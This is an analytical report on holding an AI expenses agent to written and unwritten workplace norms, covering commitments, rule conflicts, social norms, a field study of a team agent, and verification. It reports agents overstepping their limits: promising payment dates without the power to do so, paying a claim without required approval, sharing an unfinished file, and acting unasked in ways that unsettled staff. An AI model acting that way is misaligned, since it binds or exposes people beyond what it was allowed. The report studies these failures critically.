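In *Accountability as a Foundation for Requirements in Sociotechnical Systems*, Chopra and Singh allow only people and organisations as parties to a norm, so the agent itself does not appear in the table. They look for a party that is accountable for whatever the software seems to do. A department can be a party because one organisation can be a member of another.

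One proposal is that designers begin with *accountability requirements*, each of which records that one party is accountable to another for a result under some condition. Such a requirement starts as an expectation. For example, a group may have a habit that the last person out of the room switches off the lights. Once the organisation declares the habit legitimate, whoever leaves last is accountable for switching them off. A person can still violate a requirement for a good reason, as when a doctor misses a routine appointment because of an emergency and can explain why.

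Chopra and Singh applied this to an earlier study of a 501-bed hospital, where the emergency department transferred patients to a neurosciences ward and a third department assigned the beds. The clinical departments often failed to report free beds, in some cases because nurses near the end of a shift wanted to avoid an hour of tedious work. Patients also arrived with incomplete lab work. In the revised design, the ward commits to the hospital to report a bed as soon as it is free, and the emergency department commits to the patient to complete the lab work. The hospital also gives employees the power to decline work beyond their capacity, since overload can be a legitimate excuse. The redesign was done only on paper, and Chopra and Singh concede that nurses could still hide beds, though the hospital would know whom to ask for an explanation.

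The same exercise reveals a gap in the expenses rules. W1 gives the company an obligation to Clara, and W2 makes the payment depend on Tom, but no rule obliges Tom to reply. If each manager committed to decide on claims within one working day, the company would have someone to question when Clara's answer was late.

### The life of a commitment

Researchers write a commitment as C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent). For Clara, W1 becomes C(company, Clara, Clara submits a complete claim, Clara has an answer within two working days). *A Coupled Operational Semantics for Goals and Commitments* (Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith, 2019) sets out the states such a commitment can pass through.

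The commitment is *conditional* when the company has made the promise but Clara has not yet submitted a claim. When she submits one, the condition holds and the commitment becomes *detached*, so the company now owes her the result. If she gets her answer in time, the commitment is *satisfied*. If the second working day ends without one, it is *violated*. The deadline has to be part of the consequent because "Clara has an answer within two working days" is false on the first day but can still come true until the deadline passes.

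A commitment can end in other ways too. It *expires* if its condition can no longer be met, for example because Clara leaves the company without making a claim. Clara, as creditor, can *release* the company by withdrawing her claim, which ends the commitment without a violation. The company, as debtor, can *cancel* W1, which terminates the commitment if Clara has not yet claimed but violates it if she has. The company therefore cannot avoid a violation for answering late by changing its policy on the second afternoon.

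The debtor may also suspend a commitment and reactivate it later. This is reasonable while the agent waits for a missing receipt, but an agent that suspended W1 whenever a manager was slow would never count as late. The company needs another norm on who may suspend a commitment and for what reasons.

Telang and colleagues leave penalties out of the commitment. Singh's notation can express them as separate norms, because one norm may refer to the state of another. For example, the company could commit to pay Clara an advance if it violates W1.

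### Rules with exceptions

Office rules tend to collect exceptions, and a family of methods known as SLEEC, for "social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural", handles them explicitly. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, describe the basic pattern: when an event occurs, respond within a time, unless a condition holds. The exception, called a *defeater*, may come with a different response. With a calendar to skip weekends, W1 might read:

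```
when ClaimSubmitted then AnswerClaim within 2 days
unless (not receiptsComplete) then RequestReceipts within 1 day
```

Capitalised names are events, and the others are *measures*, facts that the agent can look up.

A norm that uses "unless" can be hard to interpret when it has several exceptions. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) discusses a care robot that opens the curtains on request unless the user is undressed, in which case it refuses and explains why. A further exception makes it open them if the user is highly distressed. The two exceptions conflict when the user is both undressed and highly distressed. Earlier translations into logic treated "unless" as "or", which gives inconsistent results with several exceptions. The paper instead nests the exceptions so that each one qualifies the one before it, and the robot opens the curtains for this user.

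To write such rules, Calinescu and colleagues first list what the agent can perceive and do. The expenses agent can post in team channels, which is enough to raise a question of privacy. A group that includes lawyers, ethicists, developers and users then chooses the principles that matter and finds a *proxy* for each, something concrete that the agent can check. In their own example of a care robot, the user's assent is a proxy for autonomy. Finally, the group writes the rules. If it cannot find a set that the agent can follow, the project stops, which Calinescu and colleagues regard as a good outcome.

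In *New Foundations of Ethical Multiagent Systems*, Murukannaiah, Ajmeri and colleagues (2020) doubt that asking people helps much. They cite evidence that answers to hypothetical moral questions do not predict what people do, and would rather have agents learn values by watching what people do and approve of. Their objection applies mainly to asking people to rank abstract values, and less to asking a manager how long a claim may wait.

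### Checking the rules against one another

People who write rules separately often contradict one another. Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025), in *LEGOS-SLEEC*, report a trial in which eight people, with backgrounds ranging from law and medicine to philosophy and engineering, wrote 233 rules. The software found 40 problems in them. It looks for five kinds:

- A *vacuous conflict* is a rule that can never apply without causing a breach of some rule.
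- A *situational conflict* arises only in certain circumstances.
- A *redundant* rule adds nothing to the others.
- An *insufficient* set of rules permits something that people wanted to prevent.
- An *over-restrictive* set blocks something that the system exists to do.

A redundant rule can reveal a mistake. Suppose the company wants to allow more time for claims above 500 euros, so it adds a rule to answer them within five working days. W1 already requires an answer within two, so the new rule changes nothing, and its author should have written an exception to W1. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) recommends resolving conflicts before looking for insufficient or over-restrictive rules, because contradictory rules distort those two checks.

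Calinescu and colleagues show a situational conflict in the care robot's rules. The robot must call the emergency services within two minutes of a smoke alarm. It must also call them when the user has fallen, but if the user does not assent, it must not call for some minutes. If the alarm sounds just after a user has fallen and refused help, the robot is both required and forbidden to call. Shortening the ban to one minute leaves time for the call. A second check showed that the robot could never call for an unconscious person, who cannot assent. Fixing this required a new ability to detect whether the user responds.

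A conflict between W1 and W3 is harder to see. In their simplest form the two rules are:

```
W1   when ClaimSubmitted then AnswerClaim within 2 days
W3   when ClaimSubmitted then not ShowClaim unless permissionGiven
```

A checker would find nothing wrong, because answering and showing are different events and no rule connects them. The connection is that a manager must see a large claim before the agent can give a proper answer. So the company spells out what W1 involves for large claims:

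```
W1b  when ClaimSubmitted and (amount > 500) then ShowClaim within 1 day
```

Clara's 620-euro claim now creates a situational conflict if she has not given permission, because W1b requires the agent to show the claim and W3 forbids it. The 80-euro taxi fare creates no conflict.

One repair is to ask Clara for permission first, but she can't be paid unless she says yes, so her consent may not be valid. *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (Singh, 2022) lists free will and the absence of subjugation among the conditions for valid consent. It would be more honest to split the event into two, showing a claim to its approver and showing it to anyone else, and have W3 forbid only the second. This narrows a rule that protects employees, so they should have a say in the change. Even then, someone or something must decide whether the post in Tom's team channel "showed" Clara's claim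 before the rule can apply.

Permission can also change during a task. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a health monitor tracking a patient outdoors when a new consent setting forbids the tracking. Stopping would breach the duty to monitor and continuing would breach the new setting, so the controller gets stuck. The expenses agent would face the same problem if Clara withdrew her permission while Tom was still considering the claim.

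### "You will be paid on Friday"

So far the company has written its norms in advance. The agent may have created a new norm during a conversation when it messaged Clara, "you will be paid on Friday".

In their work on accountability requirements, Chopra and Singh distinguish two kinds of commitment that could apply to this sentence. A *practical* commitment is a promise to bring something about. A *dialectical* commitment is a claim that something is true, such as a seller's assurance that they own the goods. The agent may have been promising the money or reporting what the payment schedule said. If the schedule changes, a promise would oblige the company to find another way to pay Clara by Friday, whereas a report would only oblige it to correct the information promptly. Clara cannot tell which it was, and will probably make the same weekend plans either way.

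Chopra and Singh argue in their 2018 paper that relationships like the one a promise creates exist because of public communication, regardless of what an agent believes or intends. This is their answer to the objection that a language model cannot promise because it doesn't intend anything. Their approach seems right for an office, since Clara, like anyone else, can see the message but not an intention. In his paper on consent, Singh borrows the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's three standards for judging any communication: whether it is true, whether the speaker has the appropriate beliefs and intentions, and whether it is justified in its social context. The second is very hard to apply to a language model, but the company can check the first against its payment schedule and the third against its list of what the agent may say.

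Telang and colleagues hold that no agent can commit another, so the message cannot oblige Tom to approve anything. Whether it binds the company depends on whether the sender has what Singh calls a *power*, the ability to change the norms between parties, often just by saying so. Having a power is different from having permission to use it. In Singh's example, a system administrator may not create accounts without approval from the membership department. If the administrator creates one anyway, the account works, but the organisation may later revoke it and impose a sanction.

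The expenses agent may be in the same position. The company can forbid it to promise payment dates, but if employees reasonably treat its messages as the company's own, a forbidden promise could still bind the company, much as Air Canada was held responsible for its chatbot's statements. To remove the agent's power to make binding promises, the company would have to make clear to employees that only a notice from the accounting system sets a payment date.

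The promise was also defective from the start. It had no condition, so it was detached as soon as the agent sent it, but W2 forbids the payment until Tom approves. Singh's method checks that no party is prohibited from satisfying its own commitments, and this promise would fail that check. "If Tom approves by Thursday, you will be paid on Friday" would pass, and it would expire if Tom did not respond by then.

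Software could catch such a message before it goes out. A second program would check each draft for promises, identify the debtor, creditor, condition and result of each one, and compare them with the written rules. If the message passed, the program would record the commitment in a ledger like the one Wei and colleagues tested, and watch for the payment. The hard part is recognising promises. "Friday should be fine" may be a promise or a pleasantry, and if the program logs every pleasantry, people will soon stop trusting the ledger. It would be safer to let the agent give payment dates only through a fixed form that creates the ledger entry, and to hold back any other message that mentions a payment date.

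### Formal language or plain prompt

The company could skip the notation and type W1, W2 and W3 into the agent's prompt. This takes minutes, and anyone on the staff can read the prompt and suggest changes. A language model can also apply words such as "complete" or "show" to cases that nobody listed, whereas a formal rule covers only the events and measures in its vocabulary. Calinescu and colleagues, who favour formal rules, quote Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules can cover every conceivable circumstance.

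But a prompt gives a checker nothing definite to work with. If W1 and W3 conflict, the model will resolve the conflict in its own way each time, and its successor may resolve it differently. Instructions in a prompt do influence behaviour, but even with a written policy on cancelled promises, gpt-6.1-sol failed in nearly one run in five, a rate that would make a payment control useless.

The seminar report by De Vos and colleagues contains arguments on both sides. Victor Charpenay maintains that intelligent agents should speak formal languages, even with people. Machines already use these languages with each other and outnumber humans, so he wants engineers to build interfaces that make people more fluent in them. The fixed form for payment dates follows this advice, and Clara would probably not object to it, but Tom is unlikely to want to put his complaint about the reminder in a formal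 language. Amit Chopra would combine the two approaches, using language models for the conversation and explicit norms to track how each message changes what the parties owe one another.

Timotheus Kampik, of the software company SAP, points out that businesses already use rule engines to enforce norms and verify compliance. People still have to put considerable effort into handling exceptions, deciding when breaking a norm is justified and revising the norms. A standard notation does not guarantee a single meaning either. The Open Digital Rights Language, a web standard for policies on the use of data and other digital goods, was gaining users in 2025 but still lacked a formal semantics, an exact definition of what its statements mean.

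For the expenses agent, the accounting system can enforce W2, and a ledger with a clock can track W1. W3 needs both a formal record of who has given permission and a model or a person to judge whether a message reveals a claim.

The company will then have two versions of some rules, and the versions can differ. Suppose Tom is ill and another manager approves Clara's claim by telephone. The written W2 requires "a manager's approval", but the accounting system may accept only a click from Tom. De Vos and colleagues anticipate this kind of case, in which someone justifies departing from the formal policy by arguing that it left out something the original policy allowed.

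## Norms in practice and their distance from written rules

Tom's complaint about the reminder rests on U1, the unwritten custom of raising late approvals in private. U1 is an *observed norm*, which means someone has to infer it from what group members do, what they expect of one another and how they react to a breach. Before the company can hold its agent to U1, it has to establish that the norm exists, and records of past behaviour are not enough to do that.

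### When a habit is a norm

A behaviour can be common without being a social norm. *Social Norms* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2011) gives the example of brushing teeth, which most people do every morning and would keep doing even if they thought others had stopped. In the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, which the article sets out, people prefer to follow a social norm on condition that they hold two kinds of belief. *Empirical expectations* are beliefs that enough of the group follow the rule in situations of a certain kind. *Normative expectations* are beliefs that enough of the group expect the person to follow it too, and may punish a breach. People differ in how many others they count as "enough".

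A convention needs only the belief that others will follow it. Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, gives the example of driving on one side of the road, where anyone who expects others to keep right has good reason to do the same. A social norm often requires people to act against their immediate interest, so compliance depends more on the belief that others would disapprove of a violation.

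U2, the rule that claims at the end of a quarter go first, could be either a habit or a norm, and the payment records would look the same in both cases. The clerks in the finance department may always have taken those claims first because the accounting system sends them a warning before the books close, and nobody would mind a different order. Alternatively, an employee whose claim had to wait might feel entitled to complain, and the clerks might know it.

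A norm can also exist when nobody is seen following it. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported that starving hunters among the Ik people went out alone to avoid sharing their catch. An observer would have seen no sharing, although a norm of sharing best explains why they hunted alone. Likewise, a log may contain no private reminders only because managers approve claims quickly to avoid getting one.

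The company therefore has to ask people what their colleagues do and what those colleagues think one ought to do. People may answer sincerely and still be wrong about the group. In one study the encyclopedia describes, all the landlords interviewed said they would rent to an unmarried couple, but they estimated that only half of other landlords would. This is called *pluralistic ignorance*. Every manager at the company might privately not mind a public reminder while believing that the others regard it as a reprimand. U1 would still be a norm, and Tom would still feel humiliated, because he would think his team had seen him reprimanded.

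### Institution, technology and world

When software works among people, the norms they follow in practice can differ from both the written rules and the rules the software implements. Noriega, Padget and colleagues, in *The Challenge of Artificial Socio-Cognitive Systems*, describe such a system in three ways. The *institution* is the ideal system, given by rules that prescribe how participants should behave. The *technology* is the software that implements those rules. The *world* is what the people and software agents actually do, as far as it affects the system or the system affects it. The relation between each pair must meet certain conditions, and the two diverge when a condition fails.

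The technology should *implement* the institution faithfully. It fails when the accounting system accepts only Tom's click and not another manager's approval by telephone. With an agent built on a language model, this gap is harder to find because the norms may exist only as sentences in a prompt. Dignum and Dignum note that current agents do not model norms, roles or institutions explicitly, and that good behaviour on one occasion does not guarantee it on the next. An agent might book a flight home after the last session of a conference, and next time book one for the morning of the last day because it is on sale.

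The relation between technology and the world is *control*, and it runs both ways. People operate the software, and what they see on the screen affects what they do. The software has to capture and present everything correctly. If Tom's phone cuts off the last digit of 620 euros and he approves what looks like 62, the system holds a valid approval for 620 euros that he never meant to give.

The institution and the world *correspond* when the right things in the world count as the right things under the rules, as when a click counts as an approval. Noriega and colleagues require a one-to-one match between the terms in the rules and the objects and actions in the world. The system must also reflect each participant's identity properly, and participants must be entitled to fulfil the commitments they make. An agent that posts under an employee's name violates the identity requirement, and one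 that promises Clara money it is not allowed to release violates the entitlement requirement. Correspondence also covers whether a line in Tom's team channel counts as "showing" Clara's claim. U1 corresponds to nothing in the written rules, which have no term for a private reminder.

An action can change the state of the whole system only if it is feasible in the world, admissible under the institution and processable by the technology. The approval by telephone is feasible and, on a fair reading of W2, admissible, but the technology cannot process it. The public reminder was feasible, processable and arguably admissible under the written rules, so nothing stopped it.

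The model suits an online auction better than an office. Noriega and colleagues assume that participants interact only through the system, or at least that the system takes no account of other interactions. Tom and Clara also meet in the corridor, where much of the evidence for the norms people follow in practice, such as a raised eyebrow or a word of thanks, is never recorded by any software.

### The routine on paper and the routine at work

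Organisational researchers noticed the distance between rules and work long before language models. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*, trace the research back to Lucy Suchman, who argued in 1987 that people use plans as a resource but that plans do not determine their actions in detail. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid then showed that actual work can differ fundamentally from manuals and job descriptions, and that much of an organisation's learning happens in this unofficial work. Julian Orr found that photocopier technicians diagnosed difficult faults by improvising and telling one another "war stories" about cases missing from the official documentation. In 2003 Martha Feldman and Brian Pentland distinguished the *ostensive* side of a routine, which is how people describe it in general, from the *performative* side, which is what particular people do on particular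 days.

The procedure for expenses may take four lines to describe, but a clerk who carries it out also relies on knowing that Tom ignores email on Mondays and that one hotel chain always sends its invoices late. Li and Zhao argue that this difference between the written procedure and the clerk's knowledge matters more once an organisation gives the four lines to an AI system as instructions. They divide what the instructions leave out into four gaps.

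The *boundary gap* arises because a policy normally says what to do but omits the cases where doing it failed. One example is a rule to show a dissatisfied customer empathy before discussing solutions. The rule fails with a customer who keeps asking how much the refund will be, because each further expression of sympathy makes things worse. An instruction to remind managers about late approvals also has such a boundary, which the agent crossed in Tom's team channel.

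The *runtime-value gap* arises when an organisation knows which facts matter but not what they are in a particular case. An agent may have a sensible rule for managers on leave but not know whether a particular manager is on leave today. Telling it to check the manager's calendar helps, whereas telling it to use its judgment does not supply the missing fact.

The *responsibility gap* concerns what people are supposed to contribute. The rule "Complex cases go to a human" doesn't specify which cases are complex or what the human should decide. Li and Zhao prefer an instruction such as "escalate when the customer's need type cannot be reliably determined". The company could have the agent ask the finance department whenever it can't tell whether a message would reveal someone's claim.

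Finally, organisations tend to respond to a failure by adding another prohibition, which leaves a *learning gap*. If the company forbids reminders in team channels, the agent could still embarrass Tom by copying his director into an email. It would learn more by recording that the audience of a reminder matters. Li and Zhao's method aims at this kind of lesson by comparing a case where a rule worked with one where it failed, to find the one relevant fact that differed.

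Li and Zhao also ask when it is safe to stop looking for new facts of this kind. Suppose *T* cases in a row reveal none. If the cases are independent and the mix of cases stays the same, then with 95 percent confidence the chance that the next case reveals one is at most about ln(20)/*T*. After 300 claims that reveal none, this upper limit is about one percent. But the calculation also depends on people reporting failures. Orr's technicians told their stories among colleagues, and they might have kept quiet if each story had become a dated entry with a name attached. Li and Zhao use the term *silence-induced false stability* for rules that seem complete because nobody mentions the exceptions any more. Their paper is conceptual and contains no field data, so it is not yet known whether companies that use the method end up with better rules.

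### Team Agent

*Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) provides field evidence of how an agent fares under unwritten rules. A large technology company introduced an agent called Team Agent to more than 20 teams of researchers, product staff and technical support. Over five months it gave more than 11,000 responses, in conversations totalling over 41,000 turns. Each team had its own copy, with its own memory and account. Colleagues could give that account access to chats, documents and bug reports, as they would for a new employee. Team Agent answered when tagged and also acted unasked. It filed bugs, proposed meetings and wrote to people privately about their tone. It was instructed to be friendly and sociable.

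In June and July 2026 the researchers interviewed 17 people, 11 of them software engineers, from 11 of the teams, for about 45 minutes each. They chose people with both favourable and unfavourable views, whose experience with the agent ranged from one week to five months, and asked about specific occasions when it had helped or done damage. They used the agent as a probe to bring out assumptions about teamwork that people don't normally state, not to measure how well it worked.

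The agent did some things well. It found a design document that an engineer had posted in the chat a month earlier and everyone had forgotten. When two people were dominating a channel with 1,500 members, it nudged them into a side thread, which a colleague thought it handled very nicely.

The agent's mistakes often came from not knowing how a team used its own tools. It treated every file in a shared folder as current and authoritative, so it quoted old speculative notes as settled fact. It also mistook differences between successive versions of a document for contradictions, and left so many comments that several developers lost part of a morning dealing with them. When people were thinking aloud, it turned their ideas into documents that nobody opened. It tagged one team's vice-president in 16 engineering bugs, whereas a new employee would probably have realised after one or two that vice-presidents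 don't fix bugs.

Permission to read something is also different from permission to share it. One participant had left an unfinished poster in the team's folder and told colleagues they would like it when it was ready. Team Agent then posted the link. To protect confidences, the developers had kept everything said to the agent in private out of its group conversations, but this also prevented it from acting on a confidence without repeating it, as a good programme manager does. Participants doubted that any fixed rule could determine what the agent should share, since even engineers sometimes misjudge who should know what.

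The agent also misread lively debates and interrupted them to suggest that the people involved meet. They then had to decline a meeting that neither had wanted. One participant noticed that once the agent had reacted to a request for help, colleagues stopped answering it because they assumed that someone was dealing with the problem.

The participants disagreed about how the agent should treat people. When an engineering lead used a team-wide channel to tell Team Agent to stop talking, the agent wrote to the lead privately that it would rather receive such feedback in private, the same courtesy that U1 gives to Tom. The lead was impressed and shared the message. But another participant was alarmed when the agent privately criticised a teammate's sarcastic joke. Some participants wanted the agent to challenge them as a good project manager would, while others hated software telling them what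 to do. One compared it to an intern with nine people giving it orders. In Bicchieri's terms, these teams did not yet have shared normative expectations about agents, so there was no observed norm on such questions for the agent to follow or break. A participant proposed a code of conduct for agents, with additions for each team.

Many participants thought that an agent should earn its autonomy. A new employee gets easy tasks first and more freedom after doing them well, whereas Team Agent had all its powers from the start and, as one person put it, "asserted its space". Some teams limited it to low-risk work inside their own chat. Participants noticed that the comparison with new employees was imperfect, because the agent could be excellent at debugging and very bad at manners, a combination that is rare in people. Its success at one task was therefore a poor guide to the next. Participants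 also could not easily tell whether it had learned anything. If someone asked it to respond less, it agreed, but they could not see what had changed in its memory.

The teams sometimes had less control over the agent in practice than it was designed to give them. Team Agent could send private messages only to people on a list of those who had agreed to receive them, but one participant did not remember anyone on the team agreeing to this. The safeguard was built into the software, but it depended on how an administrator filled in the list and explained it to the team.

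Several people felt watched. Some moved sensitive discussions, such as those about hiring, to chats without the agent, and one suspected the whole team was writing less. This makes it harder to learn a group's norms by having an agent observe it, because the agent's presence can change how the group behaves.

The study is limited to one company, whose staff are unusually keen to try new AI. All the authors work at Google Research or Google DeepMind, and they include the agent's core developers. The interviewers had no part in building the agent, and they controlled the choice of participants and the analysis. The developers saw only anonymised quotations and the final findings, and reviewed the finished paper. The evidence is what 17 people remembered and chose to say. Qadri and colleagues did not check it against the agent's logs, so readers cannot tell from the paper how often any of these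 mistakes occurred. The developers also deliberately made Team Agent highly proactive, and a less proactive agent might have caused less trouble.

### Two standards for 400 claims

The expenses company could put numbers on the distance between its written rules and its staff's expectations. Suppose it reviews 400 claims that the agent has handled. An auditor checks each one against W1, W2 and W3. The company also asks the claimant and the manager whether the agent dealt with them acceptably, and counts the claim as accepted if neither objects. These invented figures show how the two standards might compare:

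| | Accepted by colleagues | Not accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complied with the written rules | 340 | 12 | 352 |
| Broke a written rule | 40 | 8 | 48 |
| Total | 380 | 20 | 400 |

The agent complied with the written rules in 88 percent of cases, and colleagues accepted its conduct in 95 percent. The two standards gave the same result for 348 claims (87 percent), of which 340 passed both and 8 failed both.

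Most of that agreement arises because both pass rates are high. If the two standards were unrelated, they would still agree on about 84 percent of claims (0.88 × 0.95 for those that pass both, plus 0.12 × 0.05 for those that fail both). The weak relationship matters when the company uses one standard as a substitute for the other. An audit against the written rules would flag 48 claims, of which colleagues objected to only 8. It would also pass 12 of the 20 claims to which they did object.

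### What a mismatch can mean

The 52 claims on which the standards disagree need individual attention, because the same cell of the table can hold very different problems.

In some of these cases, the agent is at fault. If mentioning Clara's claim does not count as showing it, the reminder to Tom is one of the 12 that complied but were not accepted, and the agent should have written to him privately. The agent can also be at fault when everybody is content. Suppose it pays a 510-euro claim without approval. The claimant is pleased and the manager is glad to have one less task, but W2 exists to protect the company's money, and the survey didn't ask anyone who represents that interest.

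In other cases, the rule is wrong. For example, a claimant's hotel has sent a faulty invoice, and the agent waits until the third day for the corrected one so that it can pay the right amount. This breaks W1, but it is what the claimant would have wanted. If many of the 40 claims are like this, W1 needs an exception. A rule can also be too easy to satisfy. An agent that writes "your claim is incomplete" in the last hour of the second day may have answered on time without helping anyone.

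Sometimes the observation is misleading. An employee may accept the agent's conduct only because they never learned that it showed their claim to a colleague. A manager may object to the agent when they are actually upset about a cut in the travel budget. The log may count an answer as late because nobody set the clock to exclude a public holiday. The company should rule out such errors before it retrains the agent or rewrites a rule.

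The hardest case is one in which the practice itself is wrong. Suppose that 30 of the 40 claims handled against a rule without objection came from the company's cleaners, most of whom are migrants, and were answered late. For years the clerks dealt with the cleaners' bus fares after everyone else's claims, and the agent learned this order from past records. The clerks expect one another to follow it, office staff would complain if a cleaner's claim delayed theirs, and the cleaners have learned to expect nothing better. Both of Bicchieri's conditions hold, so this is a social norm, and the 95 percent acceptance rate includes these 30 claims.

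The fact that a norm is common practice does not show that an agent was right to follow it. Bicchieri observes that people tend to infer what ought to be from what is, but long habit gives no deeper foundation to the rights and duties they feel. She also points out that a norm can help one group exclude another and keep resources for itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the harm discriminatory norms do is not enough to end them. "Everybody does it" is a reasonable excuse for breaking a social norm that nobody follows, such as paying dues, but Bicchieri denies that it excuses a moral wrong.

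In any case, the cleaners' silence is weak evidence that they accept the practice. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that observed choices reflect habit, pressure and passing wants as well as what people value. An observer who sees someone put career before relationships can't tell whether the reason is ambition or pressure from others. Similarly, a cleaner who doesn't complain might be satisfied, or might be afraid of losing the job. The clerks may also dislike the practice, with each thinking that the others support it.

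W1 promises every employee an answer within two days, so here the written rule should prevail over the practice. But written rules are not always better than practice. If the company had written the cleaners' place in the queue into W1, the agent would have followed the rule and treated them just as badly. Some experiments now test how well agents infer unstated norms, but an agent that became very good at this would learn the bad norms along with the good.

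### Revising norms

When a mismatch shows that a rule is wrong, the company has to change it. Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, propose guiding such changes by what people value. They treat values as internal motives, such as care or security, and norms as external expectations. A sociotechnical system is in *value-norm equilibrium* when the two align, so that its members can act on their values without breaking its norms. The equilibrium doesn't last, because people join and leave, their values change, and new laws and technology alter the norms.

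Two processes can restore it. In *norm revision*, the organisation changes its norms. In *value reflection*, a member reconsiders how much different values matter, or discovers a preference. For example, Clara may not know how much she minds others hearing about her claims until the agent mentions one in public.

Ajmeri and colleagues distinguish several kinds of misalignment, with examples from a pandemic. A vaccination requirement may outlive the pandemic, most passengers may ignore a strict mask rule, and a lung patient may have to work among people without masks. These cases seem to call for different responses. The organisation could repeal the outdated requirement, while the mask rule may need better reasons or better enforcement. The lung patient needs protection even if nearly everyone else is content.

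A single breach may be noise, so they would look for patterns of breaches and objections, and would also consider whether people find a norm fair or burdensome. They suggest that members could test a norm through small, low-risk departures that they justify openly. High compliance is also ambiguous, since people may follow a rule because they believe in it or because they fear the penalty. Once the organisation has found a persistent misalignment, it would draft possible changes, let the people affected deliberate on them, and adopt the chosen one. For W1, the company might find that late answers cluster around faulty invoices. It could then let claimants and clerks choose between a longer deadline for such cases and an interim message on the second day.

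People stop trusting norms that change too slowly, and they can't coordinate when norms change too fast. Ajmeri and colleagues expect two tipping points, one where a shift in values forces the organisation to revise a norm, and one where a successful norm permanently changes what people value, but they do not say where either lies. Their paper is a research agenda, and the measures of alignment that the whole process depends on do not exist yet.

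There is also a problem of principle, because a system can be in equilibrium and still be unjust. If the cleaners came to believe that their claims deserved to wait, their values would fit the norm and the misalignment would disappear. Ajmeri and colleagues want their measures to take minority values into account, and they accept that some disobedience may be good for a system, but they don't say how much weight a minority should have. They also propose influencing members' values, which is troubling when the organisation is an employer. Edelman and colleagues would distinguish a change of values that people endorse on reflection from a drift caused by pressure or manipulation, but a measure of alignment alone would show improvement in both cases.

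U1 is an easier case because nobody seems to suffer from it, and the company could add it to the agent's written rules: "Raise late receipts and approvals only with the person concerned." The agent would then have an instruction to follow and the auditor a standard to check. But when Tom goes on holiday, the agent will send its reminders only to him, and Clara's claim will wait until he returns. The clerks always knew to speak privately to his deputy in such cases.

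## What verification can mean when people are part of the system

Suppose the agent follows its new instruction and sends Tom five private reminders during his holiday. An engineer could prove that the agent cannot send such a reminder to anyone except the person concerned, and an auditor could confirm from the log that it never did. Both would be right, but Clara would still be waiting for her money, so whether the company has "verified" its agent depends on what it set out to check.

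### Five questions about one rule

De Vos and colleagues define a policy as a rule in a form that a machine can process, and they separate three questions about it. *Validation* is checking whether the policy expresses what the people concerned need. *Verification* is checking whether the interactions, as designed, respect the policy. *Compliance* concerns whether the interactions that took place deviated from it.

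The new version of U1 fails validation because it rules out talking privately with Tom's deputy. Nobody can discover this by examining the software, because the mistake is in the rule itself. The company has to ask Tom, the deputy, the clerks and Clara.

An engineer would verify the rule by examining how the agent chooses the recipients of a reminder and showing that the design allows only one. Someone would check compliance by looking at who received the five reminders. Verification does not guarantee compliance. If an administrator has entered a shared mailbox as Tom's address, a correctly designed reminder also reaches three assistants. An agent that nobody has verified, meanwhile, may comply for a year simply because no manager was late.

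*Evaluation* means measuring how the agent behaves on a sample of situations. The company could invent 200 late approvals, some with the manager on leave, and have experienced clerks judge what the agent does. If they approve of its conduct in 190, the score is 95 percent. If the 200 cases were a random sample of the situations the agent will meet, the true rate would probably lie between about 91 and 97 percent. Evaluation can cover situations that have not happened yet, and the clerks can apply standards that nobody has written down. But evaluation only estimates how often the agent behaves well, so it cannot rule out a bad reminder in the future.

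An examination is an *audit* if someone independent carries it out and reports to a party entitled to the answer. An auditor may look into all of the other questions, including whether anyone consulted the managers about U1, whether the engineer's proof concerns the version of the agent now in use, and whether the log is complete.

Many engineers use "verification" more broadly. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) describes verification and validation together as a process of gaining confidence that a system is correct relative to its requirements. It adds that writing the specification is a separate task that must come first. That order is sensible, but the holiday problem lies in the requirement itself, so checking the system against that requirement would not reveal it.

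Making a standard precise enough to check can also change it. In *Trustworthiness and Responsibility in AI*, the report of a 2024 Dagstuhl seminar, Belle, Chockler and colleagues note that regulations are necessarily vague and rely on people to interpret them, and ask what gets lost when engineers turn them into something measurable. In U1, changing "privately" to "only with the person concerned" gave the rule a form that a program can test, but dropped the deputy from it.

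### What a checker needs to see

In the early 2000s, researchers expected software agents to enter into legally binding contracts in electronic markets. Guerin and Pitt (2003), in *Verification and Compliance Testing*, asked what anyone could verify about such agents. Their answer depends on which information is available: the agent's internal workings, its observable behaviour, or the norms it is supposed to follow. Chesani (2007), in *Specification, Execution and Verification of Interaction Protocols*, sets out the three types of verification they distinguish, here with descriptive names:

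| | What it can establish | What the checker needs | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof about the agent | The agent will always comply | The agent's internals and the norms | Before use |
| Observation | Whether the conduct observed so far complied | The conduct, or a log of it, and the norms | During use or afterwards |
| Proof about the protocol | Every interaction that follows the rules has some further property | The rules of the interaction | Before use |

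The company cannot get a proof about the whole expenses agent. The supplier normally keeps the language model's parameters to itself, and even with access to them, an engineer would have no method for deriving everything the model might write to a manager from billions of numbers. But an engineer can prove things about the code that releases payments, because it is short and the company can read it.

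Observation needs much less access. Someone with the chat server's records, the accounting system's records and a clock can check whether an employee received an answer within two working days, without knowing how the agent works. Chesani regards this kind of verification as especially important in real systems, where the participants differ so much that rules must leave them some freedom. However, it covers only observed behaviour. If Tom approves a claim in the corridor, the monitor will not detect it, and a year without violations does not prove that there will be none the next year.

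To prove something about the protocol, the company can ignore the agent and study only the rules of the exchange. Suppose the agent must request approval for a large claim, the manager can approve, refuse or name a deputy, and the agent can pay only after an approval. An engineer can prove from these rules that the agent never pays a large claim without approval. The same analysis shows that a claim can wait forever if the manager does none of those three things, which is the holiday problem. The company could have found this problem before it bought any software.

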